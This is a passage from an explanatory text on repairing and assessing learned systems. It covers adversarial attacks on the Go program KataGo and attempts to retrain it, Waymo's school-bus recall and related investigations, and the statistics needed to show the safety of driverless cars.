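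A better response is to add the behaviour worth keeping to the repair set, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with some inputs the network already handled correctly. In the worked example, requiring y(1) to stay at 1 or above makes drawdown at that point impossible. It rules out the smaller repair, so the solver lowers b instead. But someone has to think of each requirement, and each one leaves the solver fewer possible repairs. With 400 photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair any of SqueezeNet's ten layers. With 752, the solver proved that two layers could not be repaired and ran out of time on a third.

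## Retraining a Go program against a known losing strategy

Developers who have no specification to repair a system against usually retrain it instead. Researchers have tested this approach at length on KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go. In 2022 they found a strategy that beat KataGo almost every time, and for the next year and a half they and its developer, David Wu, tried to remove the weakness by further training.

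Few learned systems are better suited to such a test. KataGo plays better than any human, so a general lack of skill does not explain its losses. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he called winning an even game "currently impossible" (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). The weakness is also easy to reproduce, and the rules determine the winner of every finished game, so nobody has to label examples by hand. KataGo makes its own training data by playing against itself, and its training site lists more than 95 million such games.

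*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that an opponent can only make legal moves. A Go program also has no inherent need to give up ordinary strength to resist attack, whereas an image classifier may have to give up some accuracy.

### Search and visits

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move, plus an estimate of who will win. On each pass, called a visit, the search follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for that position, and adjusts the scores of the moves that led there.

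KataGo plays better but more slowly with more visits per move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* gives KataGo's reported speed as 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation is one visit, 512 visits take about 0.4 seconds and 65,536 take about 50 seconds. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

### The pass trick and the ring

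Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. When the opponent fills the last empty crossing next to a group, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Its network started with random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to run that network on positions of their choice, but they did not need to see its weights. They started with an early, weaker version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they switched to later versions and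 then let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was still ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, so the patch weakened it only slightly. As with the Prius brakes, people could identify the fault and write down the correct behaviour.

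Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the patched program, and the adversary found a very different strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. Even an amateur can see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

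Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), which Wang and colleagues estimate at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount removes the weakness.

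The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, according to the project's page *Human games*. A person can also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, described as an amateur in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the ring to beat several other leading Go programs.

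Wang and colleagues also looked for the fault inside the network. They compared its internal signals for a position containing a ring with its signals for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The signals were similar up to layer 25 and differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. This comes closer to locating a fault than a list of lost games would, but the researchers did not develop a fix from it.

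### Seeding self-play with attack positions

Adversarial training means training a system on cases sought out because it fails on them. Wu began doing this in mid-December 2022, when he had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides to the end, so its network learned from the results which side was really winning. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in ordinary games, and later raised it to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

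Retraining worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used a ring, but set it up a little differently.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the December 2023 network, which had been trained this way for a year. A new ring adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the ring, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the "gift attack", which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

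In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays two stones where the adversary can capture them. KataGo then needs to take one stone back but cannot, because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's groups that had looked dead survives and decides the game. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Yet KataGo's developer reported, in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from real games, where the choice of version almost never matters. Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, extra search catches it more easily than it catches a ring.

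In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the network had received about 8,000 more GPU-days of training than the December version, though only a small part of that training concerned attacks. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for about 290 more GPU-days, and it learned to build a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

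Each of these percentages came from a different adversary, so they do not form a trend. The rise from 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits may have happened only because the researchers got better at training adversaries.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Wu's method relied on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried an automatic version, starting from the 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu used, and the rest against itself.

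Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against earlier adversaries. It rarely won every game, even though the adversaries played badly by ordinary standards. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings, which a human defends against in the same way although they differed in size, position and the shape of the small group inside.

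A real attacker would not have taken part in the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and training it for longer did not help. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made a deeply searching KataGo much harder for a new adversary to beat.

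Gaining that protection weakened KataGo's play. At 4,096 visits each, the final version won only 34% of games against the 2022 network it started from, a much larger drawdown than the pass rule caused. The rounds also took a lot of computing, mainly because finding attacks required 18 times as much as training against them.

### Changing the network architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring crossings, and information about distant stones had to pass through many layers. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule would fail for groups that stretch across the board. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, can relate every crossing to every other within one layer.

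Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that play as it does, but they did not test that explanation. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

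In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million human games. Both played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of the games and the mixed network lost 23.9%. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play, and it had not been deliberately trained on rings. But Ju and colleagues tested the networks only against the original adversary. KataGo's seeded networks had also learned to beat that adversary before new ones defeated them.

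The results against KataGo and the pure transformer are easiest to compare side by side. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| Network under attack | Adversary | Network's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no defence | Original ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
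| May 2023, seeded positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, seeded positions | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, seeded positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Fresh ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Fresh ring | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
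| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares come from Tseng and colleagues, whose estimate of KataGo's training compute is somewhat higher than that of Wang and colleagues. The last share is so large because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 for the 2022 KataGo.

### Why variants of the ring survived

Wu's explanation begins with how many kinds of ring are possible. A ring may be large or small and tightly or loosely connected. It may enclose a safe group or a doomed one, and it may or may not be in a race with another group outside. Wu lists about ten such features, some with more than two options, and ten features with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Self-play covers ordinary capturing fights reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings. The network apparently cannot apply what it learned from ordinary fights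 to rings, though human players do.

An adversary stops exploring once it has a variant that works. Wu therefore expects each adversary to find one or two weaknesses, more or less arbitrarily, and miss many others. Developers can infer little about how many attacks remain from the number they have already patched.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a defence by the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Every successful attack sets an upper limit on this quantity, but a failed attack sets no lower limit because a better method might succeed. The amounts of computing in the table can therefore only fall as attackers improve. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in defences for other machine-learning models. Adversarial training stopped attacks that alter an input in one step, attackers switched to attacks with several steps, and a further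 defence against the new attacks also failed.

### Work since 2024

The KataGo project added strong new networks to its site in March and April 2026. Later that year it released networks based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here* by AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games. AI Sensei reports that these misread complicated fights less often. Neither KataGo's site nor AI Sensei gives results against a newly trained adversary, so the 2024 win rates may be too high or too low for the new networks. KataGo's published ratings don't show which, because they come from games between KataGo networks. If two networks share a weakness and neither has learned to exploit it, their games will rarely reveal it.

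Some newer research tries to reduce the effort of finding attacks, which limited the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches directly for a variety of situations in which a game-playing system does badly, without training an adversary first. If developers could find varied failures more easily, they could train against many more of them. It is unclear whether that would fix KataGo's weaknesses, since its networks failed to generalise from the examples they already had.

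### Average failure rates and worst-case guarantees

Let p(x) be the probability that situation x arises in normal use, and L(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The average failure rate is

R = Σ p(x) × L(x),

summed over all situations. A worst-case guarantee is a different kind of statement: L(x) ≤ ε for every x in the operating domain, where ε is a small limit, possibly zero. It holds however often each situation arises.

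Suppose, for illustration, that a ring forms in one ordinary game in a million, and that KataGo then loses 97% of the time. Rings add about one loss per million games, which a tester would hardly notice. Against an opponent who builds a ring in every game, KataGo loses 97% of all games. Only p(x) has changed between the two cases, while L(x) is the same. The integrity levels for continuously operating functions limit R, on the assumption that R describes the conditions the equipment will actually meet.

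Nobody has a worst-case guarantee for KataGo. Provable repair cannot easily provide one, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states and there is no short formula for identifying the winning ones.

Tseng and colleagues define an intermediate standard called human robustness. A system fails it if, at any moment, a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. The standard allows failures that people would also make, such as losing to a far stronger opponent. Every Go program they tested fails it, because an amateur can defend against the ring almost every time. The standard also suits driving, where an accident that any competent driver would have avoided is hard to defend to the public.

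### From the board to the road

A car maker could fairly object that a car has no opponent on the road. The ring adversary needed thousands of GPU-days of practice against a frozen copy of KataGo, and then steered each game towards the one kind of position KataGo misjudged. Fog and roadworks don't steer a car towards the situations its detector misjudges. They also stay the same when engineers retrain the detector, which makes them more like the original adversary, which won none of 50 games after seeded training. Retraining may well lower the failure rate for a recurring hazard, and the manufacturer can measure by how much.

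Road hazards vary even when nobody is trying to defeat the system. KataGo's retrained networks failed on rings of stones that people consider essentially the same as those in the training games. A detector retrained on one kind of overturned lorry may likewise miss another that looks no different to a driver. Large fleets will also encounter rare cases. A million cars driven for an hour a day cover 365 million hours a year, so a situation that arises once in 100 million hours will occur three or four times a year on average. Engineers working on these cases lack the perfect simulator and the exact win-or-loss result that KataGo had for training.

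Deliberate attackers weaken the car maker's objection further. Pelrine needed only records of the adversary's games, and Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop a method on an openly available system and use it on a closed one. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a small trial in which AI coding agents attacked and revised the software of a simulated car over eight rounds, and did the same for a simulated humanoid robot. Some repairs held, but some attacks kept getting through, and in the fifth and sixth rounds the attackers began to target the new defence itself. The driving part was one run on a clear 60-metre route, with one trial per attacker in each round, so it gives no usable failure rate. It also tested rewritten programs, not retrained networks.

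## The Waymo school-bus recall

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities and repairs their software while the fleet stays in service. In the autumn of 2025, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo found a cause, sent new software to every affected car and filed a recall. More cars then passed stopped school buses, and a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked.

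The correct behaviour around a stopped school bus is unusually easy to state for a driving task. When the bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. Anyone can tell from a video whether a car complied. The law does not specify how software should recognise the bus or its signals.

### From Atlanta to the recall

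On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, then passed the extended stop sign. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's preliminary evaluation on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

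Most of the evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district counted five violations after that. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

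Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed recall 25E-084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo had finished installing the new software on 17 November.

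### The cause that Waymo filed

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects. The cars have features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. The repaired software gives staying still for a bus with its signals on priority over getting out of the way.

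Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's stop sign had folded in. The company's own monitoring detected this. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release the correction ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages from 5 to 17 November, after what Waymo calls successful validation. Some of the cars in the five Austin violations after 5 November may therefore still have had the old software.

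Toyota had to rely on dealers to install new brake software in cars it had already sold. Waymo owns all its cars and updated them over the air within twelve days, which is an advantage when the cars encounter more stopped school buses every school day. But Waymo had also distributed the fault over the air. It estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect of a systematic failure.

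Waymo says which decision was wrong and which change caused it. That is much closer to Toyota's diagnosis of the Prius than saying the cars "struggle with school buses" would be. An assessor could test this explanation by replaying recorded bus encounters through the August and November software and checking why each car moved. The public filing contains no such results, so outsiders have only Waymo's word for the diagnosis.

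It also doesn't account for every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, which is a different mistake from stopping and then moving off too soon.

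### What nobody has published about the fault

Waymo has not said publicly how much of the fault lay in learned components, in rules that engineers wrote or in the people who assist the cars remotely. Developers often use neural networks to predict what other road users will do, but the filing doesn't identify the method that Waymo changed. The correction could have been a few lines of code that gave one rule priority over another, or could have involved retraining.

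School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) treats the violations as a sign that neural networks have trouble perceiving cues such as school zones. But according to the cause Waymo filed, the car had already recognised the bus and yielded to it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expects a system that relies on machine learning from end to end to have difficulty with rare situations that have their own traffic rules. For instance, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this difficulty caused the violations.

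On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing details: how the system detects and classifies stopped school buses, when a remote assistant may tell a car to proceed, what caused each incident, what relevant changes Waymo had made since March 2020, and how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply. Without a public breakdown of the causes, the recall is evidence about repairing a complete driving system, and it would be wrong to blame the failures on machine learning alone.

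### The joint tests and the winter violations

In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo some of his buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh says his staff did everything Waymo asked. Waymo said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was still reviewing the data, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026).

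The interest in light patterns suggests that Waymo was also checking whether its cars could recognise the signals, a problem its recall filing does not mention. Four hours in a parking lot can show how the lights of seven buses appear on the car's cameras, but not much of what happens at a real bus stop, where other cars may block the view or drive past. Waymo has not said what it changed as a result.

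Hafezizadeh counted "another two or three violations" after the session. The Austin total rose from 19 on 20 November to at least 22 by 19 December and 24 by the middle of January. Waymo said that its performance had improved materially since the update, and the numbers are consistent with that but don't prove it. There were five new violations in eight weeks. If two of those weeks were holidays, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced nine. But even at that rate, there would be five or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. The calculation also ignores any change in how much Waymo drove in Austin.

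### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January violations had a cause that the recall had not addressed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and on a dry road, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars in the next lane then drove past it and the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people at a distance give the car information or advice. While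 it waited, a fourth car drove past the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The automated system had behaved better than any of the five human drivers until a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB's account doesn't explain the agent's mistake or describe what the agent could see. Investigators have not yet determined a probable cause. They are also looking into a violation two days later involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

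The November update changed which of two considerations took priority when the car was waiting for a bus with active signals. That would not have helped much after an agent had said there were none. To prevent a repeat, Waymo might have to improve the agents' training or the images they get, or program the car to stay stopped whenever its own cameras detect a stop arm. A second check adds protection if the car and the agent must agree before the car moves, but on East Oltorf Street the agent's wrong answer alone was enough to send the car past the bus.

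Any assessment of this safety function should therefore include the remote agent as well as the software and sensors. NHTSA had already asked about remote assistance in December. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistance.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a report on NHTSA's latest inquiry.

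NHTSA opened that inquiry, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. It is a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall worked, and it covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified in its first evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The agency wants to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, and some of the later incidents may, like the one on 12 January, have had causes that the remedy was not meant to address.

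NHTSA gives no total, but its statement implies that newspapers have reported only some of the cases. Austin and Atlanta had together counted about 25 incidents by 20 November 2025. If NHTSA included all of these, more than 25 others must have happened after the remedy. By the end of January, the two districts had reported only eight more, five in Austin and three in Atlanta. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put Atlanta's total at nine.

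The rate may have fallen even though most of the events came after the remedy, because the fault Waymo described was on the road for about two months and the period after the repair was much longer. Waymo's months without a citation are better evidence of improvement. They include roughly 20 weeks of school, and by the calculation used earlier for brakes, 20 weeks without an event put the true rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, with 95% confidence. That upper bound is a tenth of the rate in Austin in the autumn of 2025.

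The calculation treats citations as a complete record of violations, but violations that go unobserved don't lead to citations. Koopman points out that Austin's school buses have automatic cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. NHTSA could settle the matter with data on how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, and how many they passed illegally, before and after the update.

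### Repairing a car by limiting where it drives

In its 2026 recalls, Waymo used another kind of remedy, reducing the operating domain until better software was ready. After some cars slowed for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All the affected vehicles had these interim changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026), while Waymo was still developing a permanent fix. In May the company still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

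Closed construction zones on freeways led to a longer series of repairs. In April and May, Waymo cars in Arizona and California drove into these zones or failed to recognise closed ramps. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and recalled nearly 3,900 of them in June. NHTSA describes the freeway restriction as the interim remedy until Waymo had software that could detect construction zones and stay out of them. Freeway service resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

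On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and that the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the incidents in May.

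An assessor can easily check a repair that keeps a car off freeways, because freeways have fixed locations and a car that never uses them cannot enter a freeway construction zone. Flooding has no fixed location, so a restriction on driving in bad weather depends on someone predicting where water will collect, and the pause in May suggests that this is hard.

The Austin school district had asked for an equally exact limit, based on the time of day. Waymo could have granted it in a day, without finding the cause of the problem. Koopman mentions the less drastic options of putting human safety drivers in the cars during school hours or using online bus-tracking services to route the cars away from buses. Waymo would have a reason to refuse the district's request if its cars are safer than human drivers, because taking them off the road for eight hours a day would then move passengers into more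 dangerous cars and could cause more injuries than it prevents.

### The injury record as the test of safety

Waymo argues for judging its cars by how often they hurt people, compared with human drivers on the same kind of roads. This fits safety engineers' definition of risk. In December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo often states the second figure as "twelve times fewer". Analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer.

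*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an analysis of federal data which found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while the fleet's crash rate per million miles was falling. The rate is the fairer measure of the driving system, but residents need the total to know how many crashes to expect on local streets.

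On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its peer-reviewed model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had less than a fifth of the energy at 6 mph that it would have had at 14. A comparison that starts from the same speed doesn't account for the fact that a careful driver might have been going more slowly than 17 mph before the child appeared. NHTSA opened a separate investigation that includes how the car is meant to behave in school zones at drop-off time.

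The injury record is also a poor way to detect the school-bus fault. No Waymo car hit anyone while passing a bus, so the known violations added nothing to the injury figures. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but someone is hurt only if a child is in the car's path at that moment. A car that passed every stopped bus could therefore keep an excellent injury record for a long time.

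For this reason Waymo and its critics also argue about the violations themselves. In a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better around buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Neither published the figures needed to check the comparison.

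By mid-January, about halfway through the school year, all drivers in Austin together would have committed about 3,500 violations, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of them. If Waymo's cars made up more than 0.7% of the traffic around the city's school buses, they did better than average, but if they made up 0.07%, Koopman's tenfold estimate is about right. Waymo knows roughly how much it drives near these buses but has not published the figure.

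Koopman adds that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 167 years to cover what the fleet then covered in a week, and few people would drive that far without a violation. But every car in the fleet runs the same software, so when regulators leave it on the road, the same mistake can recur in thousands of cars. A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether society should accept rare situations in which automated cars do worse if they save many lives overall. That trade is reasonable when the weakness is hard to remove, but harder to defend when the company could avoid the situation by keeping its cars off the road during school-bus hours, unless the trips people would take instead are more dangerous.

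### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare enough that even a large fleet takes years to measure them. In the first nine months of 2025 the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so r = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A fleet with no deaths needs 3/r miles to support the claim that its rate is no higher, with 95% confidence:

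3 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles.

| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed without a death | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the US average | 273 million | 2.6 years |
| At most half the average | 545 million | 5.2 years |
| At most a tenth of the average | 2.7 billion | 26 years |

One death would raise the first figure to about 430 million miles. The national average is also a loose standard for a taxi fleet, since it includes rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers. A fairer comparison would use human drivers in the same cities. If those drivers cause fewer deaths per mile than the national average, Waymo would need more miles than the table lists.

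Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet needs far fewer miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers than to compare its death rate. This is a good reason for Waymo to lead with injury figures, but it then has to assume that what reduces injuries also reduces deaths. That seems likely for ordinary crashes but less certain for rare, severe ones, such as when a car enters a closed construction zone at freeway speed.

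### How much of a record survives an update

These calculations treat all the miles as if one unchanging driver had covered them. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, from mid-September to the middle of November, and would have covered about 16 million miles at two million miles a week. If nobody died in that time, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 3 in 16 million miles, or about 19 per 100 million, which is 17 times the national average. The miles a release covers in eight weeks are therefore too few, on their own, to show that its death rate is as low as that of human drivers, even if it is far lower.

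Waymo would need to count earlier miles as well, and it has a good case for counting some of them. A new release usually leaves most of the software as it was, and an improvement in predicting other cars doesn't make the vehicle forget how to stop at a red light. Suppose a fraction w of the earlier miles still applies:

relevant miles = miles on the current release + w × earlier miles.

With 16 million miles on the current release and 300 million on earlier ones, the company would need w to be at least 0.86 to reach 273 million. That value is hard to justify. Engineers who change brake software are supposed to work out the consequences first. Waymo's engineers changed how the software predicts the behavior of other road users in August, and cars began to drive away from school buses in September. Whether or not anyone at Waymo foresaw that effect, the company's checks did not stop the release.

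The right value of w also differs by hazard. The August change may not have affected how the cars behaved at traffic lights, so almost all the earlier miles would still count there. For school buses, experience with the older software was a poor guide to the new release. Koopman argues that if the violations were new, the safe miles before them belonged to different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses, and that if the cars had been passing buses all along, Waymo either did not know or did not act. Waymo's filing supports the first possibility for the fault it describes, and any Atlanta cases from before the August release would support the second for other faults.

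Waymo could answer that its long record is evidence about the company rather than about one version of the software. If release after release has had a low injury rate, its engineers probably know how to test a release before sending it out. Assessors of brake software accept evidence of a sound process for much the same reason. But this argument is weak without many releases that caused no serious new fault, and the August release does not count as one. Even after 30 of them in a row, the same statistics would allow up to about one in ten future releases to cause such a fault.

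The law does not require an outside check before an update of this kind. NHTSA told the Atlanta newspaper that it does not approve vehicle systems in advance. But California's DMV will keep its freeway ban until Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Its statement sets no number of miles or tests that would be enough.

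## Automatic emergency braking with learned perception

Cars in which software can apply the brakes while a person drives are far more common than driverless cars like Waymo's. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make it standard in the United States, and by the end of 2023 they had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

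### From the camera to the brakes

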